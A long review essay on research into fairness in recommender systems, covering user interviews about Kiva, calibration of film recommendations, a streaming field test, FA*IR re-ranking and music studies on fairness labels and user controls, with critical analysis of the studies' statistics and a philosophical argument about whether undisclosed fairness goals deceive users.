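*Exploring User Opinions of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Smith, Fiesler and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, reports more about when people want fairness. It is also based on interviews with 30 people, mostly students, about Kiva and familiar platforms. The two papers may well use the same interviews, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

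In the 2020 paper, most participants wanted less personalisation when providers had more to lose, but none wanted to abandon it. One said bias mattered more in recommendations of homes or jobs than of films or songs. Participants also trusted nonprofits' fairness goals more than companies', which suggests that answers about Kiva are a poor guide to what people would accept from Amazon. A participant who had sold goods on Etsy sympathised with other sellers and wanted more fairness for providers. Another thought fairness should be the default, with an option to turn it off.

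The 2020 paper also contains some of the best evidence that users expect personalised results. Most participants expected even lists of popular or trending items to suit them personally, although such lists need not be personalised. This suggests that they wanted accurate recommendations, but not that they believed accuracy was the system's only aim.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a more recent survey of a broader group. In May 2025, the researchers questioned 100 US adults who used social media, streaming or music platforms, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One part of the survey asked whether platforms recommend content with equal accuracy for different kinds of users, whether they promote different users' content fairly, and whether companies should try to be fairer. These questions come closer to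 what the 2021 study needed, and people answered them online without an interviewer. But the summary of the survey's results doesn't include the answers to these questions. The questions also didn't ask whether respondents thought their own lists served any goal besides their tastes.

Of Fedorova and colleagues' 100 respondents, 92 believed that their own actions affected what platforms recommended to them, but only 57 believed that their actions affected other people's recommendations. Another 28 were unsure. So a large minority may not realise how much their own recommendations depend on what other users do.

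Twenty people had deliberately interacted with something to make it appear in other people's feeds, and 16 of them mentioned promoting particular sources they liked or supported. One did it to help creators grow. These people were thinking about providers even though no researcher had explained the issue to them, although they were answering a survey question about whether they had ever tried to influence others' feeds. Concern for providers may therefore be more common than the 2021 interviews suggest, at least for creators whom users already like. Users who help a favourite musician may still not accept a rule that helps musicians they have never heard of.

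Researchers could measure this expectation directly by showing people a list headed "Recommended for you" and asking, before any mention of fairness, what determined its order. They could offer several possible factors, including the platform's profit and help for small sellers, and vary the heading and the kind of site. People who expected purely personalised results would choose only the factors related to their own preferences.

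### Whether an undisclosed goal deceives users

The students' worry about manipulation suggests a more general argument against hidden fairness goals:

1. When a platform presents a list as recommendations for a user, it leads her to believe that the order reflects only its predictions of what she prefers.
2. If the order also serves a hidden fairness goal, this belief is false.
3. She relies on the belief when she chooses from the list.
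4. The platform knows this and does not correct her.
5. Knowingly leaving someone with a false belief that one has encouraged, when she relies on it to make a choice, is deception.

It follows that a platform with a hidden fairness goal deceives its users.

People often reply that no ranking reflects taste alone. As in the shop example, even a list without a bonus depends on other customers and favours popular items. On Kiva, staff decide which loans reach the site and choose the themes of its rows. Some users also click on things to influence strangers' feeds. On this view, users never had a purely personalised list for the fairness goal to take away, and it is odd to object to this one influence among so many.

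This reply conflates two kinds of influence. Other customers' purchases are evidence about what the user might like. The student who described the hammock and the sleeping bag understood that the system used such evidence, and could still reasonably believe it was meant to find something the buyer would want. A bonus for under-exposed providers changes the system's aim. The first premise can therefore still hold if it is about the platform's aim rather than its data.

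The reply works better against people who object only to fairness goals. A shop that ranks its most profitable products higher also has an aim other than serving the user's taste. Anyone who accepts the five premises must object to that too, and probably more strongly, since the shop gains from the user's mistake. So the reply extends the argument to commercial goals but does not refute it.

The first premise is still the weakest, because it depends on how many people hold the belief and on what the platform did to encourage it. "Recommended for you" encourages it much more than "Spotlighted by Kiva", which openly attributes the choice to the organisation. The type of site matters too. People who come to Kiva to reduce poverty may expect and want it to draw their attention to people in need. Netflix would find it harder to claim that its subscribers expect the same.

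A different defence is that users would approve if they knew. The interviews offer some support for this, though they have the weaknesses already described. But if users would approve, a platform has little to lose by telling them, and it can't appeal to their approval if it keeps quiet because it fears they would object.

A platform might leave its fairness goals unexplained for the more innocent reason that most people do not want to read about algorithms. Kiva's employees said that many lenders skip the details and look for a borrower whose story appeals to them. That justifies keeping the explanation short and putting the details on another page, but it does not justify leaving out a fact that could cost the lender money. If a fairness goal moves riskier loans up a lender's list, she may lose her $25 on a loan she thought the site had chosen to suit her.

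## Films calibrated for fairness, with and without a message to the user

Students in the Kiva interviews could only say how they expected to react to a fairness explanation. Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) measured reactions to actual lists in *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*. They gave 500 people film recommendations, adjusted some of the lists for the films' popularity or production budget, and put a one-sentence message above half of the lists. The group that rated its recommendations fairest saw the message with an unadjusted list.

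The adjustment was a form of calibration, which matches the mix of items in a list to the mix in the user's history. The method comes from the Netflix paper *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018).

### How an accurate list drops smaller interests

A viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films might expect ten recommendations to include about seven romances and three action films. Steck shows why a system optimised only for accuracy may give her ten romances.

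If the system has only these proportions to work from, its best guess for every place is a romance, which will be right 70% of the time. Guessing romance 70% of the time and action 30% would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Knowing more about individual films may not change this. In MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings, people are about 2.1 times as likely to choose the top film in a genre as the tenth. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film. The viewer is therefore slightly more likely to choose the tenth romance than the top action film, so the action films are still left out of the recommendations.

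Steck found the same pattern when he trained an ordinary recommender on about 10 million MovieLens records. For the tenth of users whose recommendations matched their viewing histories least, documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched but hardly appeared in their top 50 recommendations. If two people share an account, the tastes of the one who watches less can be crowded out in the same way.

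### Measuring the mismatch

Let *p* be the share of each genre in the user's history and *q* its share in the list. Steck measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

The sum runs over all genres, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the viewer above, *p* is (0.7, 0.3). If nine of her ten recommendations are romances, *q* is (0.9, 0.1), and the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or −0.176 + 0.330, which is about 0.15. If *q* equals *p*, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the divergence is 0.

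A list with no action films would make the formula divide by zero. Steck avoids this by blending 1% of the history's mix into the list's mix before comparing them. With that correction, the possible lists of ten score as follows:

| Romances | Action films | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.08 |

By the measure Steck uses, leaving out action films completely is more than seven times as bad as including just one. Having two romances too many is also worse than having two action films too many. Steck chose this measure partly because it heavily penalises lists that underrepresent a minor interest.

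### Trading relevance for a better mix

Calibration usually works by re-ranking. The system looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × divergence

Checking every possible list would take too long, so Steck's algorithm fills the places one by one, as LinkedIn's does. Each time, it adds the film that gives the list so far the highest value. Suppose the viewer's best romances have relevance scores of 0.90 and 0.88, her best action film scores 0.70, and λ is 0.5. The first place goes to the top romance. The table compares the two options for second place.

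| First two places | Total relevance | Divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two romances | 1.78 | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| A romance and an action film | 1.60 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

The action film takes second place although its relevance is much lower. Third place goes to a romance again, because another action film would make the list two-thirds action.

Filling places one by one does not always find the best list. *ExCalibR* (2023) reports that an exact search gives much better trade-offs between calibration and relevance, but Steck's version is fast. He tested it on the MovieLens records with different values of λ. In the table, recall is roughly the share of a user's hidden films that appear in the top ten.

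| λ | Recall | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At λ = 0.2, the divergence falls by almost a third with no measurable loss of recall, and at 0.5 it falls by 60% while recall drops by about 5%. Steck considers calibration so important that he used 0.99 as his default, which cuts recall by more than half.

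### Fairness to interests and fairness to film-makers

Steck describes calibration as fairness, but he means fairness to a viewer's different interests rather than to different people. A list calibrated by genre serves only the viewer. She may get fewer films that she would have found anyway, but the target mix of genres comes entirely from her own history.

The same method can help providers if a designer calibrates for popularity or budget instead of genre. Someone who has watched both blockbusters and obscure films will then be recommended both. The makers of obscure films gain some exposure, but only as much as viewers' existing tastes allow. If most viewers prefer blockbusters, calibration may even reinforce popularity bias overall, as Alves and colleagues point out. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) raises a similar concern about sites that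 recommend job candidates to companies, where calibration may preserve an existing bias.

Steck suggests blending other genres into the target so that viewers can discover something new. If 15% of the target is an equal mix of romance, action and documentaries, the viewer's 70/30 split becomes 64.5% romance, 30.5% action and 5% documentaries. The documentaries are there because a designer thinks she should see some, so the argument for telling her about them is much the same as for any other added goal.

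### A pilot in which almost nothing changed

Alves and colleagues wanted calibration to replace about two films in every list of ten, because with fewer changes they were unlikely to see any effect on people. They tested several recommenders and calibration methods on the MovieLens data until they found settings that replaced two, then ran a pilot with 365 members of a book review site.

In the pilot, calibration replaced an average of 0.8 films per list, and many participants' lists did not change. The groups gave almost identical answers, but the researchers could not tell whether people were indifferent to calibration or had not received any.

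The settings had failed because the participants' tastes differed from those of MovieLens users, who mostly favour blockbusters. To avoid popularity bias, the researchers had asked participants to rate films from a selection that was 70% little-known titles and included no mainstream hits, although participants could also search for other films. The resulting profiles were broad, so the ordinary recommender already produced broad lists, which left little for calibration to correct.

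The researchers then added the pilot participants' profiles to their test data, switched to Steck's method and set λ at 0.5. This replaced an average of 2.1 films per list in the main study.

### Six groups and one sentence

The main study ran for two weeks in March and April 2023. Participants rated an average of between eight and nine films and then received ten recommendations. Every group saw an indication of each film's popularity and budget next to its poster. Participants chose the one film they would most like to watch, then answered a questionnaire, mostly on seven-point scales.

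The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 83. Two groups received the ordinary accuracy-based list, two a list calibrated by popularity, and two a list calibrated by budget. In each pair, one group saw a message above the list. The message for the popularity-calibrated list warned that the recommendations might also include "some lesser known movies", the one for the budget-calibrated list mentioned films with smaller production budgets, and the one for the ordinary list mentioned both. The researchers left out the word "fairness" to see whether people would make the connection themselves.

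The table shows how many choices were films that calibration had added, and how strongly participants agreed that the recommendations were popular and "generally fair". The ratings come from the 430 people who completed the questionnaire and passed an attention check.

| List | Message | Choices of added films | Popular | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | – | 5.94 | 5.54 |
| Ordinary | Yes | – | 5.99 | 6.12 |
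| Calibrated by popularity | No | 19% | 5.46 | 5.97 |
| Calibrated by popularity | Yes | 20% | 5.66 | 5.76 |
| Calibrated by budget | No | 21% | 5.84 | 5.53 |
| Calibrated by budget | Yes | 18% | 5.65 | 5.98 |

### What people chose

Calibration added about 21% of the films in the adjusted lists, and participants made about 20% of their choices from these films. Alves and colleagues conclude that participants found the added films as relevant as the rest. That is plausible, but random choices would have produced the same result. Participants also did not favour films near the top of the list, where the recommender puts its best predictions. Perhaps all ten films suited them about equally well, or many had no strong preference and picked one that looked good enough.

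The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how good the suggestions were, how well the system captured their taste or how satisfied they were with it. This is reassuring for designers who fear that fairness will drive users away, but each group had only 67 to 78 valid questionnaires, so the study could easily have missed a small drop in ratings. A simple comparison of two groups of 70 misses a difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time.

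In the two popularity groups, 26 of the 33 films that calibration had added and participants chose came from the least popular category. In the two budget groups, only 6 of 32 came from the lowest-budget category, so calibration did little to help low-budget film-makers, even though one of these groups saw a message about smaller budgets. The algorithm worked correctly, but it followed the mix of budgets in participants' own ratings and so added many medium- and high-budget films.

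### The effect of the message alone

Among participants who got the ordinary list, those who saw the message rated the recommender as fairer. Their average rating for perceived fairness was 6.12, compared with 5.54 for those who did not see it, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations that is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The same recommender produced both groups' lists in the same way, so the message must have made the difference. Alves and colleagues think that participants connected the message with fairness and gave the system more credit than it deserved.

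The message was technically true, since almost any list of ten films "may" include some that are less well known or cheaper to make. But it could lead readers to believe that the system was promoting such films, which it was not doing for this group.

The message had a similar effect on the lists calibrated by budget, raising the rating from 5.53 to 5.98. With popularity calibration, the rating fell from 5.97 to 5.76, though not significantly. Averaged over the three pairs, the message raised perceived fairness by 0.27 points, less than half the headline difference. The message may have added little for the popularity groups because people had already noticed the less popular films. Without it, they rated their lists as significantly less popular than people with ordinary lists did.

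This last group's ratings also contradict the paper's abstract, in which Alves and colleagues write that calibration had no measurable effect on perceived fairness unless the system provided an explanation. That is true of budget calibration. But people with popularity-calibrated lists and no message gave a rating of 5.97, significantly higher than the control group's 5.54 (p = 0.03). The paper's results section classes this effect, about a third of a standard deviation, as moderate. Neither of the calibrated lists with a message differed significantly from the control, so popularity calibration without a message was the only form that clearly improved perceived fairness over the ordinary list.

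That result also warrants caution. Six groups allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers say they allowed for multiple comparisons but don't explain how. The effect of the message on the ordinary list has stronger statistical support, but it also comes from a single experiment.

### What participants meant by "fair"

In an open question that did not mention popularity or budgets, the researchers asked participants what makes a film recommender fair. Many could not say. Most of those who could said that a fair system matches the user's preferences. One wanted it to consider her mood as well, because she sometimes prefers a comedy to her usual action films. Only some mentioned providers. One of them thought it unfair to recommend only films from major studios or films with a lot of publicity.

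Most participants seem to have been thinking of fairness to users, which, as Rampisela notes, researchers commonly define by how well the recommendations serve those users. Participants could hardly have judged provider fairness, because it depends on the lists that everyone receives and each participant saw only one list. A rating of 6.12 therefore shows that people were content with how the system had treated them or liked the tone of the message, not that film-makers got a fair share of exposure.

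These answers are also some of the better evidence that users expect personalised results. Participants had already rated how popular and how expensive the recommended films were before they reached the open question, yet most of those who gave an answer still described good personalisation.

When the researchers then asked directly, participants agreed strongly, at about 6.5 out of 7, that it is fair to recommend less popular or cheaper films occasionally. So they did not think provider fairness violated personalisation, at least in small amounts. But the researchers asked this without mentioning that a less popular film might replace one the participants would have preferred.

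### Other tests with users

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found 53 papers on calibrated recommendations, and 88% of them tested their methods only on existing data. Four reported user studies. In one, 32 people rated recipe suggestions based on a shopping basket, and preferred calibrated or diversified suggestions to those most similar to the basket's contents. Two others studied popularity calibration in music, and people's reactions were mixed.

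Corrêa da Silva and Jannach also write that, in the experiment by Alves and colleagues and in one of the music studies, users perceived a list as fair or calibrated only if a label or text pointed it out. The figures above make this doubtful for the experiment by Alves and colleagues, although Jannach also worked on that paper. The claim is wrong for the music study, *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues, 2023), in which 56 listeners compared five lists without any such label and noticed that some contained more popular songs than others.

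The only field test in the survey ran on the streaming service of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) gave half of the users film recommendations calibrated by popularity and compared how often each half clicked.

Like the film study, this one began with settings that had little effect. Following common practice, the researchers first counted the top 20% of films as popular. This made most users look like fans of popular films, and fewer than 30% of the test group received a different list. Most changes also came near the end of the ten-film list, and too few people scrolled that far. The researchers therefore re-ranked only the first five films and tried stricter definitions of "popular". In a third version, they inserted less popular films at random, ignoring predicted relevance.

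| Version | Click rate, ordinary list | Click rate, adjusted list | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% count as popular | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% |
| Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% |
| Random less popular films | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% |

Klimashevskaia and colleagues conclude that a service can promote less popular films without losing users' interest. The second row is a clear sign that this depends on the settings, though only the third difference was significant by the usual standard. The random version did best, which is a problem for calibration. If ignoring people's tastes works at least as well as matching them, the extra clicks may come from curiosity about unfamiliar titles, as the researchers suggest, and that curiosity might not last.

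### Limits of the film experiment

About 90% of the participants in the experiment by Alves and colleagues came from a Brazilian book review site. More than 95% were women, and the most common age group was 22 to 25. Older people, or people who distrust technology companies more, might react differently to the same message. The researchers also built their own website for the study, and it sold nothing. In the earlier interviews about Kiva, people trusted the fairness goals of nonprofits more than those of companies, so users might trust the message less if it came from a commercial streaming service.

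Each participant made a single choice and did not watch the film as part of the study. Someone who reads the same sentence every evening may stop noticing it, or may compare it with what she sees and stop believing it. There is little research to settle this, and Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) note that work on the long-term effects of recommenders rarely deals with bias and fairness.

Choosing a film also carries low stakes. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people's sense of fairness depended more on whether the outcome favoured them than on the style of explanation. A reassuring message might therefore do much less for someone who has missed out on a job or a loan than for someone choosing a film.

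The experiment also did not test a full explanation. Sonboli and colleagues thought an explanation should include the system's goal and the reason for it, but the message described only what the list might contain. A fuller explanation might help people distinguish a system that favours lesser-known films from one that does not, or it might just raise the ratings of both.

### Checking a platform's fairness claims

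A platform that wants to look fair could improve its survey results by showing users a one-sentence message, without changing its recommender. This takes less work than calibration and doesn't risk losing clicks. An auditor therefore cannot rely on asking users whether a recommender is fair to providers.

The auditor needs the lists from before and after the adjustment, and should first check how much they differ. With the settings from the film pilot or TV 2's first trial, a platform could truthfully claim to use fairness calibration even though most lists barely changed. The auditor should then check which films benefit. Budget calibration replaced about a fifth of the list, so it would have looked successful if judged by the number of films replaced, but the cheapest films received few of the resulting choices.

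Whether exposure widens also depends on how it is measured. In the first phase at TV 2, users with adjusted lists saw fewer different films in the recommendation row than other users did (2,682 against 3,038), perhaps because they scrolled less. But they watched more different films on the service (2,884 against 2,545). An auditor who looked only at the row would conclude that exposure had narrowed, though a film-maker whose work nobody used to watch may care most about the number of different films watched.

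Surveys are still useful for finding out what users believe, as long as one group sees the message above an unchanged list. If Alves and colleagues had tested only the budget lists, the rise from 5.53 to 5.98 would have looked like evidence that people appreciate a fairer system once someone explains it. But they also tested the message with the ordinary list, and found that the rating can rise just as much when the list has not been made fairer.

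The wording of a claim determines whether anyone can check it. If a platform says its recommendations "may also include" lesser-known films, no list could disprove it. The platform could instead write, "Two of these ten films are here because you have also enjoyed lesser-known ones." An auditor could test that claim against the platform's records, and a user who had never enjoyed such a film would know at once that it was false.

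## Music listeners faced with less popular artists, fairness labels and controls

In the film experiment, calibration replaced about two films in ten. Researchers have made much larger changes to music recommendations, in one case filling most of a list with songs that few people play. They have also tried labelling songs according to the groups they represent and letting listeners set fairness goals.

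### Three lists without an explanation

In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (2024), Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues gave 40 Spotify users three lists of 25 songs each, in random order. For each list, participants could play previews, then had to pick five songs they might add to a playlist and answer questions on seven-point scales. They saw each song's title, artist and cover, but no label explaining how the lists differed.

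The ordinary list came from a collaborative filter trained on Last.fm listening records. The researchers calibrated a second list to match the mix of popular and obscure songs in the listener's profile. They re-ranked a third with FA\*IR, an algorithm that promotes little-known songs regardless of the listener's habits.

The researchers defined popularity using 172 million records, each linking one listener to one song. Hits are the most popular songs that together account for 20% of the records, but only 0.57% of the 2.2 million songs are hits. Little-known songs are the least popular songs that together account for another 20% of the records, and 76% of all songs are in this group. The other songs fall in between.

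### A minimum share at every cut-off

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) aims to guarantee a protected group, such as women or people with disabilities, a minimum share of a ranked list in job searches. Whoever runs the search chooses that share, *p*, perhaps because of a law or a voluntary commitment.

If the minimum applied only to the whole list, a site could meet it by putting every protected candidate at the bottom. FA\*IR therefore sets a minimum for the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. To allow for chance, it compares the list with one filled by tossing a coin for each place, where the coin comes up "protected" with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.5, the first three places will contain no protected candidate 12.5% of the time (0.5³), and the first four will contain none 6.25% of the time. Zehlike and colleagues reject a count if the coin would produce that count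 or a lower one at most 10% of the time. The top three may therefore have no protected candidates, but the top four must have at least one.

LinkedIn's rule, which rounds the target down at each place, is stricter:

| Cut-off | Minimum under FA\*IR, *p* = 0.5 | Minimum under LinkedIn's rule, target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Top 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Top 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Top 12 | 4 | 6 |

FA\*IR then fills the list from the top, much as LinkedIn's method does, but it sets no maximum for the protected group.

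Checking many cut-offs makes it more likely that a fair list will fail at least one check by chance. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by making each check more lenient. For a list of 40 with *p* at 0.5, a count fails only if the coin's chance of producing one that low is about 3% or less, instead of 10% or less.

Ungruh and colleagues treated little-known songs as the protected group and set *p* at 0.98, far above these songs' share of listening or of the catalogue. They chose this extreme value so that people would notice the differences, and a streaming service would be unlikely to adopt it. Without the correction, this setting requires all of the first five songs to be little known, and 24 of the 25 overall.

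The table shows the average mix in the listeners' profiles and in the three lists.

| | Hits | In between | Little known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' profiles | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Ordinary list | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| Calibrated list | 14% | 58% | 28% |
| FA\*IR list | 1% | 18% | 81% |

(The paper's text gives 10% for hits in the FA\*IR list, but the other two shares leave room for only about 1%.)

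The ordinary recommender recommended no little-known songs, although they made up more than a third of the listeners' profiles. FA\*IR raised their share to 81%, or about 20 songs out of 25. That is still below the minimum, even with a generous correction. The share varied widely between participants, so the recommender may have found too few little-known candidates for some.

### Less familiarity, more discovery

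Participants rated how satisfied they were with each list and with the songs they picked, and how useful the system was. Ungruh and colleagues found no significant difference between the lists on any of these measures. The type of list explained only about 0.5% of the variation in each.

Participants noticed the change FA\*IR made and rated its songs as less popular and less familiar. They noticed no difference between the calibrated list and the ordinary one, although an average of seven calibrated songs were little known. The calibrated list shared about 16 songs with the ordinary one, while the FA\*IR list shared only about five.

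To explain why satisfaction held up, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the questionnaire answers. In the model, familiarity affected satisfaction in two opposing ways. People thought a list was better when they knew more of its songs, so FA\*IR lowered its perceived quality by including unfamiliar ones. But unfamiliar songs also made people feel more strongly that the list introduced them to new music and broadened their taste. This sense of discovery predicted higher perceived quality and satisfaction, which offset the loss of familiarity.

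This account is plausible and would help explain why novelty lowered satisfaction in Ekstrand and colleagues' earlier comparison of algorithms but not here. Participants were looking for songs to add to a playlist, which favours discovery. Someone who wants background music while cooking may care much more about familiarity.

The model's two paths are less certain than they appear. As in the BookCrossing survey, people who liked a list may have rated it highly on every question. The discovery questions also failed a standard check of whether they measured something distinct from the other questions. Some of the link between discovery and satisfaction may therefore come from overlap between the questions.

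Participants' choices depended heavily on what the list contained. Lists with more hits led them to choose more hits, and the same was true of songs in the middle group. This is encouraging for artists with small audiences because it suggests that listeners will pick unfamiliar songs if a recommender offers them.

### Why 40 listeners cannot rule out harm

As in the film experiment, the sample was so small that the study could have missed a real drop in satisfaction. With two groups of 40 people, a simple comparison misses a difference of 0.44 standard deviations about half the time.

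Each participant rated all three lists, so Ungruh and colleagues could have compared each person's ratings across the lists. This would have removed the variation caused by some people giving high marks to everything, making smaller differences easier to detect. Instead, the reported test treats the 120 ratings as if they came from 120 different people.

The sample also included no "mainstream" listeners, who had the most to lose. Using the Last.fm data, the researchers defined mainstream listeners as the fifth of users with the highest share of hits in their histories, and "niche" listeners as the fifth with the lowest. Of the 40 participants, 19 were niche and 21 fell in between. If a fifth of the potential recruits had been mainstream, the chance of getting none would have been about one in 7,500, so either the recruitment or the way the researchers built the profiles must have skewed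 the sample.

The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, and their average age was 27. Spotify provided only each person's top 50 songs, which the researchers expanded to an average of 1,122 by repeatedly requesting similar songs from Spotify. The profiles therefore partly reflect Spotify's recommendations and may make people's tastes look more obscure than they are.

If the classification is right, the gap matters a great deal. Suppose mainstream listeners make up 20% of a service's users and would rate the FA\*IR list one point lower, while everyone else is indifferent. Average satisfaction would fall by 0.2 points, and one user in five would have a clearly worse service. A study without mainstream listeners would find no change, however many people took part.

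### Whether listeners notice popularity

Even without an explanation, listeners might work out from the songs that a recommender is favouring obscure artists. In a study by Lesota and colleagues, 56 people compared five lists and could tell which contained more popular songs. Three lists came from standard recommenders. Of the other two, one contained the most popular songs from each listener's five favourite genres, and the other contained the least popular. The table shows average agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

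| List | Matches my preferences | Many popular songs | Many unpopular songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM (standard recommender) | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.34 |
| ItemKNN (standard recommender) | 3.98 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| MultVAE (standard recommender) | 3.82 | 4.30 | 1.95 |
| Most popular in favourite genres | 3.77 | 4.14 | 2.21 |
| Least popular in favourite genres | 2.54 | 2.09 | 3.82 |

Listeners noticed differences even between the standard recommenders. They thought MultVAE's list had about as many popular songs as the list designed to contain only popular songs.

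They also liked the least popular songs much less, which seems to contradict the result for FA\*IR. However, FA\*IR picked little-known songs from the 5,000 that the recommender ranked highest for each person, while Lesota's list consisted of the least popular songs in a genre, chosen without predicting whether the person would like them. Lesota's participants also saw only titles and artists' names and didn't have to listen. Only 11 of them met the study's own standard for judging the least popular songs, which was knowing half the list. The low score may be partly because people are reluctant to say that songs they have never heard match their taste.

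Lesota and colleagues cite an experiment by Ferwerda and colleagues in which 170 people rarely noticed popularity bias in music recommendations. They attribute the fact that their own participants noticed it more to how those listeners judged the songs. They compared them with their usual taste, which may be easier than judging popularity in general.

The study also tested a standard measure of the mismatch in popularity between a listener's past songs and her recommendations. The measure correlated moderately (0.44) with the impression that a list contained many popular songs, but almost not at all (0.03) with how well the list matched the listener's preferences. A service could therefore reduce this mismatch without pleasing listeners more, which is roughly what happened with Ungruh's calibrated lists.

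A listener who notices obscure songs may still not guess that the recommender is trying to help the artists.

### What happens when listeners are told

In the interviews about Kiva, many students said they cared about fairness to providers once someone had explained it. In *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices and Perceptions*, Dinnissen, Khan and colleagues (2025) studied what people do with such information. They asked 18 participants to think aloud during a playlist task, gave them insights into the fairness and diversity of the recommendations, and interviewed them in depth.

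The information helped participants reflect on their selections, but they chose according to taste. Some of their choices conflicted with the values they expressed. Dinnissen and colleagues conclude that listeners need support in acting on their values. Alternatively, people may sincerely want musicians to have a fair chance but not think it is their job to achieve this through their own playlists, just as someone may support public funding for opera without wanting to go.

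*Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation*, a 2026 study by Khan, Herder and colleagues, measured whether labels changed people's choices. The researchers asked 28 people living in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs by personal preference. Eight songs were mainstream, and the other 12 included three from each of four categories: women artists, classic rock from the 1970s, songs associated with LGBTQ+ culture, and songs in French, German or Dutch.

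After ranking the songs, participants tried to sort them into the categories and compared their answers with the researchers'. They then saw their original ranking with each song's category labelled, and could change the order.

Of the 28 participants, 24 changed nothing, and the other four made only small changes. The table shows the average rank of each category, where 1 is the best possible and 10.5 is the middle.

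| Category | Before labels | After labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 9.34 | 9.43 |
| LGBTQ+ culture | 10.42 | 10.21 |
| Women artists | 11.13 | 11.02 |
| Non-English songs | 11.50 | 11.55 |
| Older songs | 12.02 | 12.05 |

Khan and colleagues think participants felt committed to their first ranking, since people tend to stick with a decision even when they learn something new. They advise showing fairness information before users choose. This advice is sensible, but they did not test it, because no group saw the labels first.

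There are simpler explanations too. The researchers asked people to rank songs by how much they liked them, and learning that a singer is a woman gives a listener little reason to like her song more or less. Participants had already spent two tasks on the categories before the final ranking, so they learned hardly anything new from the labels. Reordering 20 songs by hand also takes effort.

The songs were also poorly suited to testing provider fairness. The researchers chose famous songs so that participants would recognise them, and took the women artists from a list of the century's top female performers. Moving Lady Gaga up a ranking would do very little for women who struggle to find an audience. Labelling an unknown singer as rarely recommended would give listeners a better reason to change their minds.

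Some participants did not accept the categories. One found it useless to classify music by its author's attributes, and others disagreed about what counted as European or retro. A platform that labels artists by gender, nationality or sexuality has to choose definitions, and listeners who dispute them may pay less attention to the fairness goal.

Khan, Herder and Kaya (2025) report a somewhat more favourable result in *Effects of Representation Nudges on the Perception of Playlist Recommendations*. Participants appreciated labels that drew attention to minority groups if they agreed that the group was a minority and needed attention. Some changed their playlists as a result, especially when the change suited their taste.

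The three studies are compatible if labels mainly affect close decisions. A listener who likes two songs about equally may use a fairness label to choose between them, but she will rarely give up a song she loves for one she doesn't. In the example of the six engineers, small differences in relevance led to large differences in exposure, so labels that sway only close decisions could still be useful, but only to artists whose songs appear in the list.

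### Giving listeners the controls

A platform can let listeners decide how a recommendation list is made, instead of asking them to choose fairly from a fixed one. Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff tested a prototype of this in 2025 (*User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*). It had four sliders, each running from 0 to 100 and starting at 50. One ran from niche to popular songs, and the others from sameness to diversity in artists' gender, artists' nationality and genre.

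In 42 sessions, participants aged 19 to 25 each chose ten favourite songs and set the sliders. The prototype sent the songs and settings to one of OpenAI's GPT language models, with detailed instructions on what each setting meant, and the model suggested ten songs. The table gives the average settings and what participants said about each dimension afterwards.

| Slider | Average setting | Did participants call it important? |
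|---|---|---|
| Popularity (0 = niche, 100 = popular) | 45 | About two-thirds did |
| Artists' gender (0 = same, 100 = diverse) | 43 | A slight majority did |
| Artists' nationality (0 = same, 100 = diverse) | 49 | Most did not |
| Genre (0 = same, 100 = diverse) | 22 | All but one did |

Participants' clearest preference was for less variety. They wanted music from the genres they already liked. This need not harm little-known artists, who work in every genre. *User insights on diversity in music recommendation lists*, an earlier interview study, reports that listeners clearly distinguished between diversity within their preferences and diversity outside them. For example, a jazz fan who sets the genre slider to 0 might still enjoy an obscure jazz pianist.

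Averages near the midpoint can hide strong disagreement. Participants who called gender important tended to move its slider a long way, while those who called it unimportant barely touched it. People could move the slider in either direction, so those who called a dimension important did not necessarily want more fairness on it. Someone who cared a great deal about artists' gender might have asked for less diversity.

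Participants rated the prototype about 5 out of 7 for fairness and about 5.5 for control, and the two ratings were closely correlated (0.84). They rated their experience of fairness and control on existing music services at only about 3.5. Khan and colleagues conclude that the sliders improved people's experience.

The researchers acknowledge that the study can't establish this, because every participant had the sliders. Participants compared a new system, which a researcher had just shown them in person, with their general memory of other services. Their answers about those services were also inconsistent.

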